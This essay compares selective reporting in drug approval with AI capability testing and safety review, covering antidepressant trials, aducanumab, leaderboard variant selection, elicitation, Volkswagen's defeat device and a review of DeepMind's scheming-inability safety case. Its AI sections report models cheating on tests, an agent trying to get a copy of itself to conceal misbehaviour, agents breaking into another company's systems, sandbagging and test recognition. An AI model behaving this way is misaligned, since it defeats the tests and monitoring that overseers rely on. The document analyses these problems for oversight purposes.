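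The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the main outcome. Journals published all but one of these, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a critical review from the same year. Twenty-three trials remained unpublished. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reuses the data, shows that the unpublished share ranged from zero for fluoxetine to two-thirds for bupropion. Of the trials that the FDA had not judged positive, only 11% appeared in journals with a conclusion that matched the FDA's. The others were unpublished or were reported as more favourable than they were. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have thought that nearly all of them had succeeded.

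Selective reporting in journals made antidepressants look more effective than they were. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations of patients' depression scores in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the journals overstated it by about a third. For individual drugs, the overstatement ranged from 11% to 69%.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). The average overstatement fell by half, to 0.05 standard deviations, and disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. However, the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials,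 so that comparison leaves out much of the unfavourable evidence.

Two of the four drugs accounted for all the misreporting. Journals published vilazodone's two positive trials but not its five negative ones. If a useless drug had a 5% chance of passing each trial, it would pass two out of two 0.25% of the time, but at least two out of seven about 4% of the time. A doctor reading the journals could not have known which figure applied. Disclosing all seven trials to the FDA did not prevent vilazodone's approval, but it let the agency weigh the failures.

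With desvenlafaxine, the problem was partly the choice of analysis. Two trials had failed separately, but one article combined them and used a different method of handling patients who dropped out. The combined result was statistically significant, and the abstract featured it. The separate failures first appeared on the fifth page of the results section. Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the original method and found an advantage of only 0.10 standard deviations, which could easily have been due to chance.

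The improvement between the two groups of drugs is encouraging but uncertain. Four drugs are a small sample, and a company's decisions to publish its trials are probably not independent of each other. In the meantime, leading medical journals had announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 US law had made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part, but they acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought about much of the improvement without them. Enforcement was weak. By their account, the government had left more than $5bn in potential fines uncollected, and many journals still published unregistered trials.

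### Trial registration and the fall in positive results

If investigators used to pick the best of several outcomes, the share of positive trials should have fallen once they had to name the main outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for such a fall in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) reported a benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%).

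Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones. Seven of the 30 earlier articles did not specify a main outcome. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which their investigators could have presented as the main result under the old rules. Investigators could then have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the 25 later trials (48% to 56%), depending on how many of the twelve were also among the two successful trials. That is close to the success rate before 2000.

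Kaplan and Irvin warn that their comparison does not show that registration caused the fall. The registered trials were also the later ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference. For example, ordinary medical care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add a visible benefit. The institute was also directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials, but few of the earlier ones. Unlike the audit rules in Gujarat, registration was not assigned at random.

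Kaplan and Irvin found less support for some other explanations. Tougher comparisons do not explain the fall, because the share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo barely changed. A loss of industry support does not explain it either, since companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials. Investigators had published the great majority of these large trials, so unpublished failures are unlikely to have distorted the comparison much.

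Differences in what the trials measured may explain part of the fall in the share showing a benefit. Of the 30 earlier trials listed, roughly 16 used an intermediate outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, compared with four of the later 25. These outcomes are usually easier to improve than survival. But the fall remains among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks and similar events. By a rough sorting, seven of the 14 earlier trials showed a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

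Low success rates are also common in other very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviews 120 of them, and only 33 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Registration probably explains part of the fall in success rates that Kaplan and Irvin found, because so many of the later trials could have reported a better result instead. How large a part is unknown, and their sample contains no trials run by a company seeking approval for its own drug.

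### What the drug regulator can see

Turner and colleagues judge journals against the FDA's files because the agency receives a company's trial plans before the trials begin, receives the results of failed trials, and can analyse the data on individual patients itself. Each of these guards against a different way of selecting evidence.

| What the applicant might do | What a reader of journals has | What the FDA has |
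|---|---|---|
| Leave out a failed trial | The trials that were published | The results of all mid-stage and late-stage trials |
| Switch to a more favourable outcome | The outcome that the article presents first | The plan, submitted in advance |
| Choose a more favourable analysis | The authors' own analysis | The patient data and its own statisticians |

Public registration gives journal readers some of the same information, but they still have to compare the registered plan with the published article, and they rarely have the patient data. Turner and colleagues also recommend registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's methods and provisionally decides whether to publish before the results exist. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, though few were major medical journals. A safety reviewer could similarly agree before a test which results would count as a pass.

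A drug trial is hard to conceal from the regulator because it involves doctors, patients and hospitals. But an AI developer can run a capability test overnight on its own computers. It could try a test in private, register it only after the model passed, and then run it again for the record. A registration rule for AI would therefore need a way to reveal unregistered tests, such as automatic logs that the developer cannot edit.

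Registration also has a drawback, because investigators sometimes discover important things that they did not plan to look for. To reduce this drawback, a reviewer should take an unplanned analysis into account immediately if it suggests danger, since the applicant had no incentive to look for it. If the analysis suggests that a drug works, it should normally lead to another trial with that outcome named in advance. The FDA did not require such a trial before approving aducanumab.

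### Aducanumab and the reviewer who changed the test

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen started two large trials of the drug in 2015 and stopped both in March 2019, after an independent committee found that they were unlikely to meet their main goal. The FDA nevertheless approved the drug in June 2021. The agency had the trial plans and the data, so missing results were not the problem.

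The main account of the approval is *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report from the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, both then chaired by Democrats. It draws on more than 500,000 pages of documents. Two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research discussed the data with Billy Dunn, the director of the FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference. Biogen then argued that further analysis of the incomplete trials could show a benefit, and the FDA agreed to do that analysis jointly with the company.

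Over the next year, Biogen and the FDA had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. Biogen's application rested mainly on one trial that now appeared successful. The FDA's own statisticians objected that the results as a whole were inconsistent. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing each trial, it has a nearly 10% chance of passing at least one of two, even before anyone tries alternative analyses.

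The working group also made the roles of reviewer and applicant less distinct. The FDA and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for a meeting of outside advisers in November 2020, which gave the company an early view of the agency's position. FDA staff asked Biogen to take one paragraph that the agency had written and move it to the company's own section. According to the two House committees, the document did not adequately represent the disagreement within the FDA. Working this closely with a company can lead to regulatory capture, although the FDA staff may have been motivated mainly by the lack of treatments for a terrible disease.

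Other safeguards worked at first. None of the 11 outside advisers recommended approval. On 7 April 2021 an internal FDA council also gave unfavourable feedback on approval by the normal route, which requires evidence that patients benefit. The agency then turned to accelerated approval, which requires only an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a marker reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It chose the reduction in amyloid as the marker, told Biogen on 28 April and approved the drug on 7 June, without asking the outside advisers about accelerated approval.

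Pre-registration prevents an applicant from choosing the pass criterion after seeing the results. With aducanumab, the FDA made that choice, so a rule that bound only the applicant, Biogen, could not have prevented it. A reviewer of AI safety cases could likewise decide, after a model failed the agreed test, that a different test was good enough.

### The defence of the approval

Accelerated approval is lawful and exists for diseases without good treatments. HealthDay's *Congressional Report Slams FDA, Drugmaker Over Approval of Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm* reports that Biogen defended itself by citing an internal FDA review from May 2021, which found no evidence that the agency's contacts with Biogen before the application were inappropriate. But the same review found that the collaboration had exceeded the norm in some respects and that a joint briefing document was the wrong choice when the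 agency's own experts disagreed.

In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, had slowed patients' decline in a trial of nearly 1,800 people. This result offers some support for the marker, because it makes it more plausible that removing amyloid can help. It doesn't show that aducanumab helped anyone, and the FDA did not have this result when it approved aducanumab.

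The FDA also had a reason to worry about discouraging research. AJMC (2025), a healthcare publication, reports that in two disputed approvals, possibly including this one, the agency's leaders said companies might lose their funding and stop working on diseases without viable treatments. Henry and Ottaviani discuss a related model by the economist McClellan, in which a reviewer gradually lowers the standard for approval after bad results so that the company keeps investigating. But lowering the standard after the trials have finished produces no further evidence unless the company has to run another trial. The FDA did require one for aducanumab, but gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete it.

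### What approval was worth

Biogen estimated that aducanumab could bring in as much as $18bn a year at its peak. The first approved label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people at an early stage. The FDA recommended this wording. Biogen's staff had doubts about the evidence and safety for other patients, but according to company documents, Biogen had no plan to object. A month after approval, following public criticism, the label changed to recommend starting treatment only at the stages Biogen had studied.

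Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year, but several hospitals and insurers declined to use or pay for it, and it earned Biogen only $3m in 2021. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. Approval lost most of its value because the organisations that had to pay for the drug examined the evidence themselves. An AI developer that wins permission to train a model for its own use might not face a second check like this.

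### Whether aducanumab was an exception

The health department's inspector general later looked for similar problems in other approvals. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) examined 24 of the 278 drugs that had received accelerated approval from the FDA's main drug centre by the end of 2021. It raised concerns about three: aducanumab, the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen, and a drug meant to prevent premature birth. For aducanumab and eteplirsen, the FDA had considered analyses outside the companies' original plans. The agency approved all three drugs despite objections from its own reviewers, outside advisers or both.

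The other 21 approvals did not raise such concerns, which suggests that the protections usually work. But three in 24 is not an estimate of how often they fail, because the inspector general deliberately included ten drugs that people had already criticised and picked only the other 14 at random. For two drugs from the 1990s, the files contained too little information to show whether the companies had followed their plans. The inspector general did not judge whether any approval was right. Two of the three disputed drugs, including aducanumab, have since left the market.

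Poor records made it harder to check the FDA's conduct. Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals* reports that the agency's files showed 13 meetings with Biogen, while congressional investigators had found at least 40. Outsiders can see how a reviewer reached its decision only if the reviewer keeps and discloses records of its dealings with the applicant. A rule that makes the applicant disclose every trial does not require this.

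In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and made it easier to withdraw a drug afterwards. Congress also told the agency to create a council to promote consistent decisions. The council met twice in 2023, and the FDA's report on its work that year was one page long. The inspector general recommended that the FDA keep better records of its meetings and define which applications must go to the council for advice. The FDA accepted the first recommendation but rejected the second, so it can still decide case by case whether a disputed drug goes to the council.

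## How AI test results depend on who runs and reports them

The best-documented case of AI developers choosing which test results to publish comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by user votes. A user types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operator, LMArena, converts the votes into a score for each model, using a method similar to chess ratings.

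*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could enter several unnamed variants of a model on a leaderboard, see how each scored, and publish only one score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models. They counted 43 from Meta when they included the separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found none from academic labs.

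How much this selection raises a model's score is disputed. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent results from their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in their summary but about 50 points from testing 20 in the main text. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on how widely the variants' scores spread, and that Singh and colleagues chose that spread arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain shrinks to zero as new users vote.

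Singh and colleagues also tested the leaderboard by entering the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck alone would separate two identical models by about 12 points on average. Luck can therefore move a model several places, but one pair of scores can't show how much a company typically gains by entering a model more than once. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

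New votes correct for luck, as LMArena argues, but they do not remove a variant's lead if it leads because it suits voters' tastes. LMArena considers choosing such variants a benefit, because private testing helps companies find their best model. However, a model can improve on one test without improving much elsewhere. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on data from the leaderboard, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that an AI judge scored that test, so the result does not show what human voters would prefer.

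Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score and limit how many variants a company can test at once. LMArena kept private testing. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. A safety reviewer could similarly require a new test after the developer has chosen which model to submit.

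The reviewer would also need to check that the tested model is the one the developer intends to use. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the Llama 4 model that topped the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

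### Several scores for one model

A single model can also get very different scores depending on how the tester counts its answers. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

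| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. A developer could cite 270 hours to customers and 11.3 hours to a safety reviewer, and defend either choice. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure how well a model does the work it was given. But finding and exploiting a weakness in a test is also a skill, and it may be the most important one to measure if the safety case concerns cyber-attacks.

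The harness, the software that controls which tools a model can use and what it remembers between steps, can matter as much as the scoring. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness, so memory mattered far more than the amount of reasoning.

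ARC Prize labelled both scores clearly, but people sometimes quoted them without the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the standard harness. TNW had also made this comparison. The like-for-like figures were 62.7% and 7.8%, still a large improvement.

OpenAI had already argued for the richer harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Changing two memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI said that its own products use these settings, so the higher score better reflects what customers get. This argument is reasonable and applies equally to tests of dangerous abilities, where a reviewer should want to know what the model can do with the best available software.

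Published scores can also change without explanation. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra and found that the company had changed five scores within hours. The reported rate at which Astra made things up fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%. OpenAI said it had made the changes to give its best estimate of how the available models perform, and some of the changes favoured its rivals. But two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report did not give the number of questions in the test used to measure that rate. A claim about a model's ability that omits the set-up is only a claim about one test configuration, a point that *Frontier Lag* (2026) applies to academic studies.

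A developer may also have paid for the test. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, and had apparently told its creator, Epoch AI, not to disclose this until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI said that o3 scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Outsiders could not take the funding into account until the announcement, although the funding does not show that the score was wrong.

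### When a low score is worth more

A developer wants high scores when advertising a model but may want low ones when writing a safety case. In the chatbot example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer had to show that the model scored below a danger threshold on every test. While a high score proves that the model can do a task, a low score proves only that one team, with one set-up, did not get the model to do it.

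Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. A team can do this badly by writing weak instructions, withholding tools, stopping the model early or allowing it only one attempt. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A developer can truthfully report only the single-attempt rate, but that rate doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to succeed by trying repeatedly.

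Weak elicitation also saves money, so a developer may gain from it even without intending to mislead. A reviewer who sees a low score cannot easily tell whether the developer deliberately held back, ran out of time or tested a model that lacks the ability.

The computing limit that testers set can have a large effect on results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that tests with a fixed limit can systematically underestimate what models can do, especially newer ones. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, AISI estimated that time horizons double every 67 to 91 days under lower limits, but every 40 to 50 days when models can use 50 million tokens (small units of text). Testers normally publish much lower limits. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists 16,000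 tokens for one medical test and a million for FrontierMath. Its own experiments allowed up to 50 million per attempt on hacking challenges.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger token limit barely improved one model's results on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. A developer could therefore justify a limit by showing that the model's success rate stopped rising below that limit. Few outsiders can check this if the developer publishes only the final score.

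Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives two examples of how much elicitation can affect test scores. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. On part of another such test, Anthropic got 0.21 from its Claude Sonnet 3.6 model, while METR had got 0.51 from it. Anthropic said its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman admits to choosing striking examples, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. They also do not show that either company weakened a test on purpose, and DeepMind corrected its own figure.

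*CT0* (2026) notes that OpenAI's reports on its GPT-5 series count a hacking challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. This tends to produce a higher estimate of the model's ability than a single attempt would, so it is a cautious choice for safety. But the reports omit the token limits and other settings that an outsider would need to repeat the test.

A model can also score low because it refuses to answer, and an attacker who removes or bypasses its safeguards could still use the ability that the test missed. For this reason, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results both before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the finished one, presumably so that refusals would not hide what the model could do.

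### What company reports leave out

A reader can judge a low score only if the developer explains how it ran the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared reports on three leading models from spring 2025 with *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed with advice from 23 experts. None of the reports fully described how the company tried to draw out the model's abilities, and none specified which results would have disproved the company's conclusions. Reed and colleagues chose relatively open companies, so others probably disclosed less.

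Their study also shows how the choice of test format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct answer per question. On a harder version, which required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling, so it could not show that o3 was better. OpenAI had said which format it used, and the test's creators recommended the harder one only after OpenAI's report.

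Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts, so readers would have seen only a moderate improvement. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others.

Even when companies gave such comparisons, they did not always explain why the results were reassuring. Stein-Perlman points out that o3 matched or beat experts on three of OpenAI's four biological tests. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why o3 was still below that threshold or what result would have led it to conclude otherwise.

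Companies' claims changed within months. In a later post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, so they relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. This counts against the idea that developers always play down danger, but it shifts the incentive to safeguard testing. A company that relies on safeguards gains if its testers fail to break them, so it has less reason to hire the most skilled attackers or give them enough time.

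The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies report chemical and biological results in varying detail, or withhold them because publication could be dangerous. It concludes that it is unclear whether these tests underestimate or overestimate the real risk. An approval regime could let a reviewer see the sensitive details privately, but the public would then have to trust the reviewer.

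Outside testers may have limited access or independence. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on confidential information about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that OpenAI reviewed the report only for confidentiality and that METR changed no conclusions because of the review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the break-in. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

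Goyal and colleagues also tested how an auditor might catch a developer that answers a test question with the model's response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small models and varied how much an auditor could see. Access to the models' internal calculations improved detection more than extra questions or computing power did. The models were far simpler than frontier AI, so the result may not apply there, but it suggests that an auditor who sees only answers would struggle to detect this kind of fraud.

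### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

The car industry provides a clear example of a product tuned to its approval test. Regulators used to approve cars largely on laboratory tests, in which a car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised these tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

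Repeating the laboratory test would have given the same clean result, so back-checks like those in Gujarat would have missed the fraud. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens exceeded the limit by 5 to 35 times, while the BMW generally met it. American regulators investigated after the engineers' report came out in May 2014, and Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models, Volkswagen admitted using the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

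The US Environmental Protection Agency responded by adding tests under conditions it did not disclose to manufacturers. In the European Union, new types of car have had to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test since September 2017. Officials were already planning the road test before the scandal. Traffic and weather make road results less consistent, so the rules at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Since 2020, the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

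An AI developer could do something similar by training a model to fail known tests of dangerous skills while keeping those skills for other uses. Secret tests written by the reviewer would make this harder. Monitoring a model in ordinary use could also help, but it is less informative than measuring a car on the road, because a car emits nitrogen oxides on every trip, while very few users ask a chatbot to help with a catastrophic attack. When a developer needs approval before training, there is also no ordinary use to monitor yet.

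### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Test tasks often look artificial, and the model's training data may describe similar tests. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the developer can report every result honestly and still leave the reviewer with a false impression of the model. Penalties for deception would not prevent this, because nobody at the company would be trying to deceive the reviewer.

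While testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed the model reasoning about its test environment. OpenAI also shared incidents with METR, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected such obvious misconduct, but warned that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

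A reviewer can make tests look more like ordinary work, or examine the reasoning a model writes before it answers. That reasoning is more useful if the developer has not trained the model to make it look good, and METR praised OpenAI for avoiding such training. Looking inside the model may also help. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send the model questions failed.

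## Outside reviews of safety arguments by Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Outside reviewers need access to information to judge a developer's safety argument. In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviews that safety case almost entirely from published documents. Anthropic, by contrast, showed its outside reviewers confidential material and answered their questions. Neither company needed a regulator's approval, so both had less reason to game the review than a company seeking approval would.

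### The scheming inability case

DeepMind's top claim, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning it had goals its developer did not intend. This is an inability argument, like the one in the chatbot example, so it does not require DeepMind to prove that the model's goals are good, which would be harder.

The argument has two branches. The first is that a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's ability to know what kind of system it is and where it is running, and to use that knowledge.

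DeepMind set the stealth threshold by comparing the model with an employee. In its view, ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for, so a model under similar oversight would have to be just as skilled to succeed. For the situational awareness threshold, it cited expert consensus. It used five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness to show that the model fell short of these thresholds. In one stealth test, the model had to spot an opportunity for subversion and then hide what it had done. In most of the awareness tests, it had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file.

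If a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause harm, DeepMind only has to show that it lacks one of them. But Barrett and colleagues argue that one ability might be enough, in which case DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both. Suppose DeepMind is 90% sure that the model lacks each ability, and the two judgements are independent. The chance that the model has both is then 1%, so DeepMind can be 99% confident in its case if harm requires both abilities, but only 81% confident (0.9 × 0.9) if either is enough. The judgements may not be independent either, because a model that deliberately did badly on tests (known as sandbagging) could have distorted both.

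### How the reviewers worked

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and examining safety cases, and concluded that it worked well. Bloomfield helped develop the method, so he had a stake in that conclusion.

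Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. Two of them then took one branch of the argument each, went through it step by step, criticised each other's work and listed the defeaters they found. The team also worked out its own risk pathways, meaning ways a model used inside the company could cause severe harm. If one of these pathways needed neither stealth nor situational awareness, DeepMind's account of the danger would be incomplete.

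Barrett and colleagues found several such routes. In one, a safety researcher tests the model in an isolated environment but mistakenly gives it a privileged account and open internet access. The model can then send passwords outside the company without having to hide its actions or work out where it is running. In another, staff rely on the model for so much of their code that they no longer understand the systems they supervise, and harm can follow even if the model has no hidden goals. They judged the mistaken-permissions scenario moderately plausible but did not test it.

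Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, arguing that DeepMind had not shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm. The team did not claim that the model would cause such harm. In the counter-cases, it challenged DeepMind's reliance on test results, its reliance on human oversight, and its lack of evidence about how the company was run.

### Gaps in the claim and its evidence

DeepMind's paper never defined "severe harm", and without a threshold nobody can say what would disprove the claim. Elsewhere the company had described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to choose their own: more than $1bn of economic damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

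The paper also did not describe the system or its setting. It did not specify whether the "model" included the tools, memory and monitoring around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Barrett and colleagues wrote their own description of such a system, with 11 components, and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model itself. The other components matter because stored notes and instructions can reveal where a model is running, which gives the whole system an awareness that the model alone may lack.

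DeepMind's comparison with employees assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so the reviewers looked for exceptions. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2bn or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460m. Neither incident required exceptional stealth, because ordinary controls failed to stop a bad change.

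CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1bn threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that they have nothing to do with scheming. That would fairly defend the body of the paper, which mostly discusses harm through scheming, but not the top claim, which isn't limited to scheming. And if an honest mistake can pass the usual checks and do this much damage, a deliberate change that looked like a mistake might not need exceptional stealth.

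Some of DeepMind's sources supported weaker claims than it cited them for. It cited two works to show that a model needs at least basic situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues found that one, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness but does not establish a minimum level. DeepMind did not mention that the other, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, also discusses ways that AI can go wrong without any situational awareness. In its diagram, DeepMind promised "threat modelling and examples" for the premise about human oversight, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion.

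Nine of the 11 awareness tests were variations on the configuration-file task, so the reviewers counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. They thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that two others were weak evidence against it. In one of the tests that counted against the claim, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

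Barrett and colleagues then asked how much more likely the results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model could not reliably do these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use.

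An invented example shows how much this depends on test quality. Suppose a reviewer starts out 50% sure that a model lacks an ability, and a model without it would fail the tests 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, a failure raises the reviewer's confidence to 95%. If a model with the ability would fail half the time, because the tests are narrow or the model is sandbagging, a failure raises confidence only to about 66%.

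The counter-case about test results also includes a more general objection to relying on tests alone. Where a failure could be catastrophic, engineers typically have to show that its probability is around one in a billion. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, they would need about three billion independent tests without a failure. A regulator that applied this standard to frontier AI would reject every safety case based only on tests of behaviour, including honest ones, so it would have to specify what other evidence it would accept.

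Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the safety case had informed any decision. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public summary of the model and its tests, cites the case, but DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory in its later safety framework. The reviewers nevertheless judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision. If DeepMind wrote the case only as research, it never committed to supplying some of the missing parts. The gaps are much more serious if it relied on the case to deploy the model.

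DeepMind took little part in the review. Mary Phuong, lead author of its paper, clarified the top claim before the project started. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded the claim broadly on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers do not report any comments.

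### Possible explanations for the gaps

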